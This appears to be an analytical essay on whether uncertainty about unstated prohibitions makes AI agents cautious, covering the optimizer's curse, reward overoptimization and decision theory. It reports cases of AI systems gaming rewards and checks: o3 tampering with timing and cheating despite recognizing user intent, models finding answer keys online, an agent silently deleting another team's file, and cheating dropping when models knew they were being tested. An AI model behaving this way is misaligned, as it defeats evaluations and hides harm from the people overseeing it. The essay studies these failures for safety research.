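# Does uncertainty about forbidden outcomes make bounded optimizers cautious?

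## The claim: unknown prohibitions should make an agent careful

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change what happens next. Designers usually set its goal with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent looks for actions that earn high numbers. Writing a good reward function is hard because the designer has to foresee every way the agent might do harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a programmer with a full definition of the bad outcomes could build in a ban on them, but that nobody can write that definition for a complex environment.

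One proposal is to have the agent treat its instructions as incomplete. If it can also search only so far among possible plans, it may avoid strange or extreme outcomes, since any of them might be something its designer would have banned. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) gave an early version of this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*, where a robot that is uncertain about its reward can plan in a risk-averse way, or ask for help, when the right answer is unclear. They also called uncertainty "only half the battle", because the robot has to be unsure in the situations where its instructions are unreliable.

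Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar route worth 10 points or an unfamiliar one worth 12. The unfamiliar route may cross somewhere the owner would never want a robot to drive but didn't think to mention, such as a school playground. If unknown prohibitions make an agent careful, the robot will take the familiar route and give up two points.

### Two kinds of not knowing

The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, or to assign probabilities to several actions, in its current situation. It compares policies by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If the familiar route earns 11 on clear days and 9 on days with heavy traffic, and both kinds of day are equally common, its expected value is 10.

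These points are a proxy reward, the score the designer wrote down. The true reward is what the owner wants, including prohibitions the designer didn't write down. The forbidden set contains every outcome the owner wants avoided, whether or not anyone could list them all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how the proxy and true rewards can differ. In their example, an engineer named Alice trains a robot on grass and dirt, rewarding it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Later the robot meets lava. Its terrain detector was not trained on lava and produces a meaningless reading, so the reward computed from that reading is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into the lava. Because Alice's training ground has no lava, a reward that ignores lava and a reward that punishes it lead to the same driving there. The robot's good record in training therefore gives no evidence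 about which of the two she meant.

The robot can work out the odds of a traffic jam by counting jams, and nobody disputes how bad a jam is. But it could have a perfect map of the unfamiliar route and still not know whether crossing a playground counts as bad. Driving the route again won't settle this, because the proxy reward is 12 every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) make the same distinction formally in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. In their terms, an ignorant agent has wrong probabilities about its environment, while a misaligned one has the wrong utility function, meaning the wrong scores for outcomes.

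### A bounded optimizer and a bounded goal

This literature uses "bounded" in two senses that are easy to confuse. A bounded optimizer has limited search, knowledge or computation, so it finds good options but not always the best one. Tětek and colleagues define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice always has an expected value within ε of the best available.

That definition does not favor caution. Suppose the robot is guaranteed to choose within two points of the best proxy reward. Both routes qualify, so the guarantee does not determine which one it takes. Limited knowledge does not favor caution either. Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent which maximizes perfectly, but whose scores are off by at most ε at each step, loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in true value, where γ is the factor by which it discounts each later step. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, that is 2 out of a possible 100. But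 the bound applies only when the error is small everywhere, so it does not cover a missing prohibition, which is a large error in a few places.

Limited search makes an agent less likely to stumble on an extreme plan. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues observe in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that many AI systems optimize mildly only because they lack resources and capabilities, and that designers can rely on this less as systems improve.

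A bounded utility function, unlike a bounded optimizer, is a goal whose score has a maximum. Soares (2017), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in a talk at Google why this maximum fails to prevent excess, even though an agent that reaches it has nothing left to gain. His example was the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. In the transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It floods the workshop even though it gets no bonus for extra water. The broom is also a bounded optimizer, because its program looks through as many actions as time allows and takes a high-scoring one.

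Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, explains the reasoning. The broom maximizes its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never reaches exactly 1, because a camera might be faulty or a memory corrupted (Cromwell's rule is the principle that one should not be absolutely certain of such things). Another bucket raises the probability slightly, so adding one always scores higher than stopping, and the broom keeps going for as long as it has buckets.

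A "good enough" rule that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 lets the broom fill the cauldron and stop, but doesn't require it to. Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, however extreme it is.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a good argument on the other side. It recommends training AIs to value resources along a curve that flattens out, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α at 0.01 per dollar, $394 gives about 98% of the greatest possible utility, so the AI prefers a 51% chance of being paid about $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. A risky attempt to seize power is then not worth taking, even for an AI with bad goals. Forethought grants that the argument fails once an AI is nearly certain that the attempt would succeed.

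The two arguments are compatible. An agent with a ceiling on its score is reluctant to gamble with what it has, but it will use idle resources to become slightly more certain, so much depends on whether an extreme step can backfire. If the broom is 99.9% sure its cauldron is full, more buckets don't lower its expected score. But it would reject a plan to seize the town's waterworks that leaves the cauldron empty one time in a hundred, because that would lower its expected score.

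Researchers have begun to test whether training can give language models this kind of risk aversion. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma language models to behave as though the description were always in their prompt. They then changed the format of the test questions, such as by placing the decision within a longer task. On four kinds of altered question, the best Qwen versions chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. On Gemma, the direct methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the exact degree of risk aversion.

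Even a perfect result would not establish the claim about unknown prohibitions, because an agent can avoid risking its own winnings without caring about what is allowed. Forethought warns that an AI with too high an α would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, because the theft is less risky.

### What "conservative" can mean

For Cohen and Hutter, a conservative agent takes a novel sequence of actions only when it is quite sure that its model of the world extends to the new case. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) want an agent to recognize an unfamiliar situation and call on a mentor, who shows it what to do. An agent that abstains, say by staying in the depot, is similar because it also declines to decide alone. "Conservative" can also mean staying close to ordinary behavior.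 Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a planner that makes a burrito from shop ingredients because people usually make burritos that way, even if it could build one with nanomachines. Quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the better-scoring portion of ordinary actions, are also conservative in this sense.

These usually lead to the same action, but not always. Suppose human couriers drive the unfamiliar route every day. A robot that avoids anything it hasn't tried will stay off the route, one that imitates the couriers will take it, and one that asks first will wait for the dispatcher. If the couriers habitually cut across the playground, the imitator will too. Asking would catch the mistake, provided the dispatcher knows about the playground and has time to answer.

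### Learning what is allowed

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a conservative concept boundary, the designer shows the agent examples of what is fine instead of listing what is banned. The agent then learns a narrow rule that covers those examples.

Arbital illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which are nothing like the examples. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is also simple and more conservative, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still but slightly more complex. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest rule that fits, but it can't be used to find a fifth member. The aim is a reasonably simple rule that includes as few cases as possible.

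The burrito example shows why this might help with prohibitions nobody thought of. An agent that has seen five burritos and five other objects has no reason to add "and not poisonous" to its rule unless one of the rejected objects was a poisoned burrito. Even then, showing it a burrito laced with botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin. A narrow rule drawn around five wholesome burritos could exclude both poisons even if nobody had named them. But the rule has to cover burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look identical to a wholesome one on camera.

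A commenter on Arbital asked whether this is just a classifier, a program that sorts cases into yes and no, with a heavy penalty for each wrong yes. But that penalty applies only to mistakes on the examples supplied, which don't include the ricin burrito.

The rule can be too loose or too narrow. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers. If its concept of a screwdriver is too loose, it may make absurdly tiny ones because they are cheap to make. If the concept is too narrow, the system will report that it cannot make a screwdriver at all, because it cannot copy any of the 10,000 exactly. They leave open whether there is a natural concept in between. For the delivery robot, the equivalent might be "paved streets like the ones I have been sent down", which excludes the playground and perhaps also a good new road.

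### The four premises

For uncertainty about the forbidden set to keep the robot on the familiar route, four things have to be true.

1. The agent gives unfamiliar outcomes an appreciable chance of being forbidden.
2. Its decision rule lowers their value for that reason.
3. A safer option exists, and the agent can identify it.
4. The uncertainty survives learning, and search does not find places where it is wrongly low.

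To decide what an agent should be uncertain about, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating two reward functions as equally likely if they would have produced similar behavior in training. By that standard, the robot should consider that the true reward might penalize playgrounds. It can do so only if it can represent "playground", and learning systems often miss the feature that matters. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photos of Soviet tanks were taken in sunshine and all those of American tanks under cloud, so the network learned to detect brightness. It should have identified that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and requested clarification. Taylor and colleagues add that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so nothing triggers such a request.

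Two robots with identical doubts can still take different routes if one averages over its guesses about the true reward and the other plans for the worst of them. The robot that averages will take the unfamiliar route whenever that route's average reward is above 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not expect doubt alone to produce caution, so they combined it with risk-averse planning.

Caution helps the robot partly because it has a familiar route. Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to tell them apart. Caution doesn't help there, because trying an action may lead to permanent low reward and avoiding it may mean missing permanent high reward. They prove that an agent that can ask a mentor for help, and can carry lessons over between similar situations, will come to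 do nearly as well as the mentor on average while asking less and less often. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. The total shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent rises from 3/4 with one dimension to 21/22 with ten, which is barely better than never improving.

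The last premise is the one most likely to fail as agents become more capable. Taylor and colleagues accept that a system unsure of its goal may take great care around the people who know the right one, but the care disappears if the system becomes "confidently wrong". In their example, a system concludes that people value only the sensation of pleasure, then gathers resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates. Such errors matter more when an agent searches more options. Suppose the robot's sense of what might be forbidden wrongly marks one forbidden route in a thousand as safe. A robot that considers two routes will seldom encounter the error, but a planner that considers a million forbidden routes will find about a thousand of them marked safe, and if some of those score higher than any permitted route, it will choose one. Arbital raises the same worry about conservative concepts,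 noting that under enough optimization pressure, even a narrow rule may turn out to include a dangerous case.

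## How trained agents exploit extreme values of a reward

An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many options tends to pick one whose score is too high, even when the scores are right on average. It should therefore expect the result to fall short of the score. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for human decision-makers in *The optimizer's curse*, and the effect applies equally to software.

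### Why search favors errors

Suppose 100 options are all worth 0, and someone estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, so about two thirds of the errors lie between −1 and 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one means choosing the one with the largest positive error. The average highest estimate rises with the number of options, from about 1.5 with 10 options to 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million.

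In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller when the options truly differ, because a good option can then be chosen for its true value, but it shrinks slowly. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, a person picks the best one 73% of the time and should still expect the result to fall 0.54 short of the estimate. The original paper put this shortfall at 0.22 because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

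An option can be worth less than it appears without being harmful. If the true values of the 100 options also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option appears to be worth 3.5 but is really worth about 1.8. That is still a good choice, and searching more options would improve it further.

A missing prohibition changes this because it is a rare but very large error. Suppose each option has a one in a thousand chance of being forbidden, in which case it scores 10 but is worth −50. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of ten options gets an average true value of about 0.6, slightly better than picking blindly. With 100 options the average is about −3, and with 10,000 it is close to −50, because the agent almost always finds a forbidden option, which outscores every permitted one.

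Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the delivery robot's familiar route is known to be worth 10, while its estimate of 12 for the unfamiliar route has a standard deviation of 3. If routes in this town average 8 points with a standard deviation of 2, the corrected value of the unfamiliar route is about 9.2, and the robot takes the familiar one without needing any special preference for caution. This result depends on the prior expectations. If new routes usually turned out better than old ones, the same correction could favor the new route. Assuming that routes vary by about 2 points also makes no allowance for a route that is far worse than average, such as one that crosses a playground.

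Without such a correction, errors push an agent toward the actions it knows least about. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. Suppose an agent has tried one action 100 times and nine others once each, and all ten are truly worth 0. If a single try has an error with standard deviation 1, the average of 100 tries has an error with standard deviation 0.1. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose the familiar one about one time in 400, because all nine other estimates would have to be lower. Many training methods also value a situation by the action with the highest estimate, which passes the overestimate back to earlier situations.

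More tries would normally correct an overestimate, because each disappointing result lowers it. But a forbidden action does its harm when the agent tries it, and the proxy reward may never reflect that harm. An agent that learns only from a fixed record of past behavior cannot make more tries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models. Strong optimization moves a model toward outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

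### Early cases

The best-known early case is an agent steering a boat in the video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as its agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

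*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, lists similar cases from those years. In one, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer would think the claw had grabbed it. Ryan Carey later tried quantilizers in three environments with similarly faulty rewards.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents behave better. They built four environments with faulty proxy rewards, covering traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' ability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the noise in what the agent observed. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

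In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once the agent's ability passed a threshold. In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy reward is average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp so that the cars on the highway never had to slow down. If twenty cars all merge and travel at 25 meters per second, that is also their average speed. If one waits forever and the other nineteen travel at 30, the average rises to 28.5. The agent's behavior changes abruptly once it is skilled enough to discover that blocking works. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen true reward improve with size.

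In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same kind of decline in language models. A reward model is a learned function that predicts how people would rate an output. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model (6 billion parameters) in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored its outputs with the large one.

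One of their methods was best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This is the setting of the optimizer's curse, with a reward model supplying the estimates. They measured how far the selected outputs had moved from the language model's usual ones by the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true reward gained followed the curve

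R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how quickly the reward rises at first and β how quickly errors eat into it. For reinforcement learning the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (round numbers chosen for illustration), keeping the best of 16 outputs gains about 0.9. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 outputs and falls to about 0.8 with 10,000, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

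Larger reward models delayed the decline. A KL penalty, which penalizes the trained model for moving away from its starting behavior, did not raise the true reward at a given distance from that behavior. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Other researchers have since tried pessimistic corrections, which lower a score where the reward model seems unreliable.

### Language-model agents

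A language model has read a great deal about what people want, so we might expect it to do better than the boat. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* by converting the AI Safety Gridworlds into text. Jan Leike and colleagues designed these nine small puzzles in 2017, and in each one an agent moves around a grid. In five of them, the reward the agent observes (the proxy reward) differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants (the true reward).

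The researchers first ran four models without training on the puzzles, for 100 episodes each. In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a shortcut crosses a penalty square, and the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, a simplified CoastRunners, the agent collects points by crossing arrows in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. The average scores were as follows.

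| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao do not give the rate at which models took the shortcut, but the scores allow an estimate. In the original puzzle, the supervisor is present half the time and the penalty is 30 points, so an agent that always crossed the square when unsupervised would average a gap of 15 between its observed and hidden rewards. The four models' gaps range from 13.5 to 17.1, so they seem to have crossed it nearly every time they were unsupervised.

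It is less clear that the models were exploiting a reward. The prompt gave each model the grid, its own symbol and the four possible moves, but didn't mention a goal, score or supervisor. The models took the shorter path whether or not the supervisor was there, possibly because they didn't know the square was bad. A model can also score well by accident. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on the hidden reward because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect.

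The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored very badly on both the observed reward and the hidden, true reward. After training on Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its run ended before it had settled. Training therefore improved the hidden reward considerably, but the observed reward was still about 15 higher for both models.

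In Boat Race, the trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The two larger ones earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models found an easy source of points and never tried a full lap. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking did drive laps and earned an observed reward of only 24. The observed reward hardly distinguishes the two behaviors, so even if the trained models had tried laps, training would have done little to favor them. Wang and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of simplified rewards, which can give the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated one.

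Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a training method that credits individual steps. None changed the outcome. Training also included a small KL penalty throughout.

More capable models have cheated on realistic tasks, apparently knowingly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed, and prevented the system from timing the run correctly.

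METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. These figures may be too low, since METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

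METR also varied the instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each version. Under the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate was 95% when METR added a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". With so few runs, these differences could be chance, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs under every version.

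Developers now report such rates themselves. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes results on coding problems that have no honest solution, where the conservative choice is to admit failure. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the card, the model cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, or 37.5% with the instruction. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time, or 3.8% with the instruction. So a plain prohibition made this model cheat less. But the prompt named the forbidden behavior, and the original claim is about prohibitions that nobody has named.

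*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes outside tests from December 2026, in which the security company Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. An agent that was properly unsure what it was allowed to delete would have asked first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0% for the newer Gemini 4 Neon.

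Low rates like these may partly reflect models' awareness that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If it holds up, some of the apparent caution depends on being watched, as in the Absent Supervisor puzzle.

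### What the agents were unsure about

Most of these agents did not represent any uncertainty about their reward. The CoastRunners agent received a score, with no information that the score stood for performance in a race. Pan and colleagues gave each agent one proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues used a reward model that returned a single number with no indication of how reliable it was. These agents therefore did not meet the first of the four premises, that the agent gives unfamiliar outcomes an appreciable chance of being forbidden. The experiments show what happens when an agent optimizes a faulty reward without uncertainty, so they can't show that uncertainty fails to help.

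In Boat Race, a little doubt about the designer's goal might have been enough to make an agent complete laps. Suppose the agent thinks its designer is equally likely to want arrow crossings or progress around the track. Using the scores above, laps are worth 24 if the goal is arrow crossings and 48 if it is progress, for an average of 36. Stepping back and forth is worth 22 and 0, which averages 11. The agent would therefore choose laps without being especially cautious. But it would first have to consider progress as a possible goal, which the original CoastRunners agent had no means of doing.

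When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip task adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. It was not simply agreeing with an accusation, because on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions did fit what the user wanted. In the chip case, at least, o3 could recognize that the user would object, but this did not stop it. The premise missing in that case is therefore the second, that the agent's decision rule lowers the value of an outcome because it may be forbidden.

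METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and cheating often does. A model can therefore learn what people disapprove of in one part of its training and learn to do it anyway in another. What the model says when questioned afterward is also different from a probability it used when choosing. Nobody designed o3 to weigh several possible rewards, so its behavior is only weak evidence about agents that are designed to do that.

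### Whether limited search protects

Weak agents often miss exploits, but a designer can rely on this only while the agent is bad at its task. Before their training, the Qwen2.5 models did not show the gap in Absent Supervisor that appeared later, but they could hardly solve the puzzle either. Many of o3's attempts at cheating also failed.

The protection also depends on how much search happens during training, as well as how much the agent does for each decision. An exploit that one attempt in a million would find will almost certainly turn up in 10 million training attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful behavior more frequent. The CoastRunners agent only had to come across the lagoon at some point and have training reinforce what it did there, without working out in advance that circling would score well.

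Limited search can even cause the failure. Çağatan and Zhao's models settled on the first easy source of points because they explored too little. In another puzzle, Island Navigation, several models learned to walk into the water because this ended the episode and lost them fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model was capable enough to reach the goal, and so did better on the true reward, but the model's other runs did not do this reliably.

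More capable models do not always exploit a reward more. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model gained less from being optimized against the same reward model, and that its true reward did not fall any faster. Rogero finds the recent evidence mixed. A study by the coding company Cursor and one using the benchmark ImpossibleBench generally found more cheating in more capable models, with exceptions for GPT models in Cursor's study and Claude models in ImpossibleBench. The benchmark SpecBench found less cheating in more capable models. Yet METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model from June 2026, cheated more often on its suite of software tasks than any other public model it had tested there.

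The difference between being able to find an exploit and tending to use it helps explain these results. More capable models are better at finding exploits, and Rogero finds that the exploits are becoming more sophisticated. The range from 0.8% to 62.8% in Gray Swan's tests suggests that the tendency to use them depends on training and that developers can reduce it. Models also have less need to cheat on tasks they are good at.

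Blocking known exploits helps, but a capable agent may look for others. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answers online. It recovered the answer key in two runs and failed in sixteen others. When the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions that gave its agents access to solutions, the agents tried other commands. A list of banned actions, like a list of forbidden outcomes, can leave out some that should be on it.

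Task difficulty also affects whether agents cheat. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes started cheating again on harder versions. On an easy task, even a limited search will usually find an honest solution, and the agent has no reason to look further. Good behavior on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of what the same agent will do when it can find an exploit but not an honest solution.

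## Reward uncertainty in an agent that maximizes expected value

If an agent maximizes expected value and cannot learn anything more about its reward, it acts exactly as if the average of the rewards it considers possible were certainly the true one. It can be very unsure what its designer wants and still be no more careful than an agent without doubts. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call this result well known and base their case for uncertain agents on those that can still learn about their reward.

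### Why the doubt averages out

Suppose the delivery robot assigns probability p to the unfamiliar route crossing forbidden ground, which would reduce the reward by L points. The route is then worth 12 − L with probability p and 12 otherwise, so its expected value is 12 − pL. The familiar route is worth 10, so the robot avoids the unfamiliar one only if pL is more than 2. This requires p to exceed 0.02 if L is 100, or 0.2 if L is 10. If L is 1, the robot takes the unfamiliar route even when it is certain that the ground is forbidden.

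Only the product of the probability p and the loss L affects the choice. Suppose one robot is certain that the route is worth 11 points. Two others value it at 12 points before accounting for a possible loss, but one sees a 1% chance of losing 100 points and the other a 50% chance of losing 2. All three robots value the route at 11 and take it, despite their very different degrees of uncertainty.

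The same is true of longer plans. Let P(o|π) be the probability that policy π leads to outcome o, and let R(o) be the reward for that outcome. Averaging the policy's expected value over all the rewards the agent considers possible gives

E[Σ P(o|π) R(o)] = Σ P(o|π) R̄(o)

where R̄(o) is the average reward for outcome o. How much the possible rewards disagree does not appear on the right-hand side. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) contains a proof for agents that act over many steps, adapted from an earlier result by Ramachandran and Amir. The equation assumes that the probabilities of the outcomes are the same whichever reward is true. That assumption fails if someone who knows the true reward can step in and stop the agent.

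If the robot thinks unknown ground is as likely to be good as bad, it has no reason to be cautious. A 50% chance of gaining 1,000 points and a 50% chance of losing 1,000 cancel out, and the route is still worth 12. If good surprises seem slightly more likely, the robot will seek out unfamiliar ground. Bad surprises may be more likely, because people have arranged their towns and homes to suit themselves, so a random change will usually make things worse. But a robot that believes this avoids the playground because it expects the playground to be bad on average, and it would avoid it just as firmly if it were certain the result would equal that average.

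Uncertainty can even make an agent bolder. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) study language models trained on human feedback with a KL penalty of strength β. One way to derive this kind of training assumes that the probability that an output is optimal grows exponentially with its reward r. If r is uncertain, the output's effective reward under this derivation is β log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ + σ²/(2β). With β at 5, an output with a mean reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 has an effective reward of 10.9, which is higher than that of an output whose reward is certain to be 10.5. To get caution, the researchers have to add an imaginary adversary who shifts the reward downward, which is one of several rules that penalize uncertainty.

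### How large to make the penalty

A designer who wants a cautious robot could make L, the penalty for crossing forbidden ground, very large. If L is a million and the familiar route is safe, the robot avoids the unfamiliar route when its chance p of crossing forbidden ground is above two in a million. But if the familiar route also has some chance q of crossing forbidden ground, the robot compares 12 − pL with 10 − qL, and avoids the unfamiliar route only when p exceeds q by more than two in a million. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that finely, so the robot's choices would depend mostly on errors in its estimates. Staying in the depot might also be unsafe if the parcel contains medicine.

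An infinite penalty makes this worse. Any option with a nonzero chance of being forbidden then has an expected value of minus infinity, and an agent that follows Cromwell's rule gives every option such a chance, so it cannot use expected value to rank its options. The agent could instead choose the option with the lowest chance of being forbidden, but it would then ignore how much good each option could do and might never leave the depot.

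In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show that this difficulty also arises for theories other than expected value maximization. In their main example, the devil visits a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. He offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 swaps the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years and has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working. Accepting every swap is reckless. Stopping at any point is timid, because it means turning down a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other way out is to give up transitivity, the rule that an option must be better than everything its inferiors are better than.

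Beckstead and Thomas point out that losses raise the same problem. If penalties have no upper limit, an agent that maximizes expected value will accept any certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. A limit on L prevents this but creates a different problem. Suppose one death reaches the limit, so that the penalty for a thousand deaths is no larger than the penalty for one. The robot will then prefer a 1.0% risk of killing a thousand people to a 1.1% risk of killing one.

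A moderate L works well enough for ordinary deliveries. But to set one, someone has to know roughly how bad the forbidden outcome is, and the claim about unknown prohibitions concerns outcomes that nobody has thought about.

### Absolute constraints

Another approach is to stop looking for the right L and forbid some acts regardless of their value. Barrington (2023) argues for this in *Absolutist AI*. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people. Either its designers would want that, or the AI has the wrong goals. If the prior probability was one in a million that the designers would want it and one in a hundred that the AI has the wrong goals (illustrative numbers), the AI's conclusion is about 10,000 times more likely to come from wrong goals. A ban would therefore almost always improve the AI's behavior.

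Barrington also prefers a ban to giving the AI a false belief that makes the forbidden act look bad. For example, designers might teach an AI that some group of humans is worth more than any number of happier artificial beings, so that it never replaces the humans. A capable AI might find evidence against this belief or draw unwelcome conclusions from it. It might infer that humans are valuable because of their DNA and fill the world with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings.

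Bans are hard to apply to acts that are only possibly forbidden. Banning only the acts that are certain to kill would allow an AI to take a 90% risk of killing someone, but banning any risk of killing would forbid driving to the supermarket.

Barrington's solution is to calculate the expected seriousness of an act's violations and round it. Suppose crossing a playground has a seriousness of 1 and the robot rounds to the nearest 0.1. A route with a 4% chance of crossing one rounds to zero, so the robot judges it on points alone. A route with a 6% chance rounds to 0.1, and the robot rejects it in favor of any route that rounds to zero, however many points it would earn. If the violation were a thousand times as serious, a 4% chance would count as 40 instead of zero. If the robot instead ignored small probabilities, a slight chance of killing a billion people would count no more than an equal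 chance of killing one.

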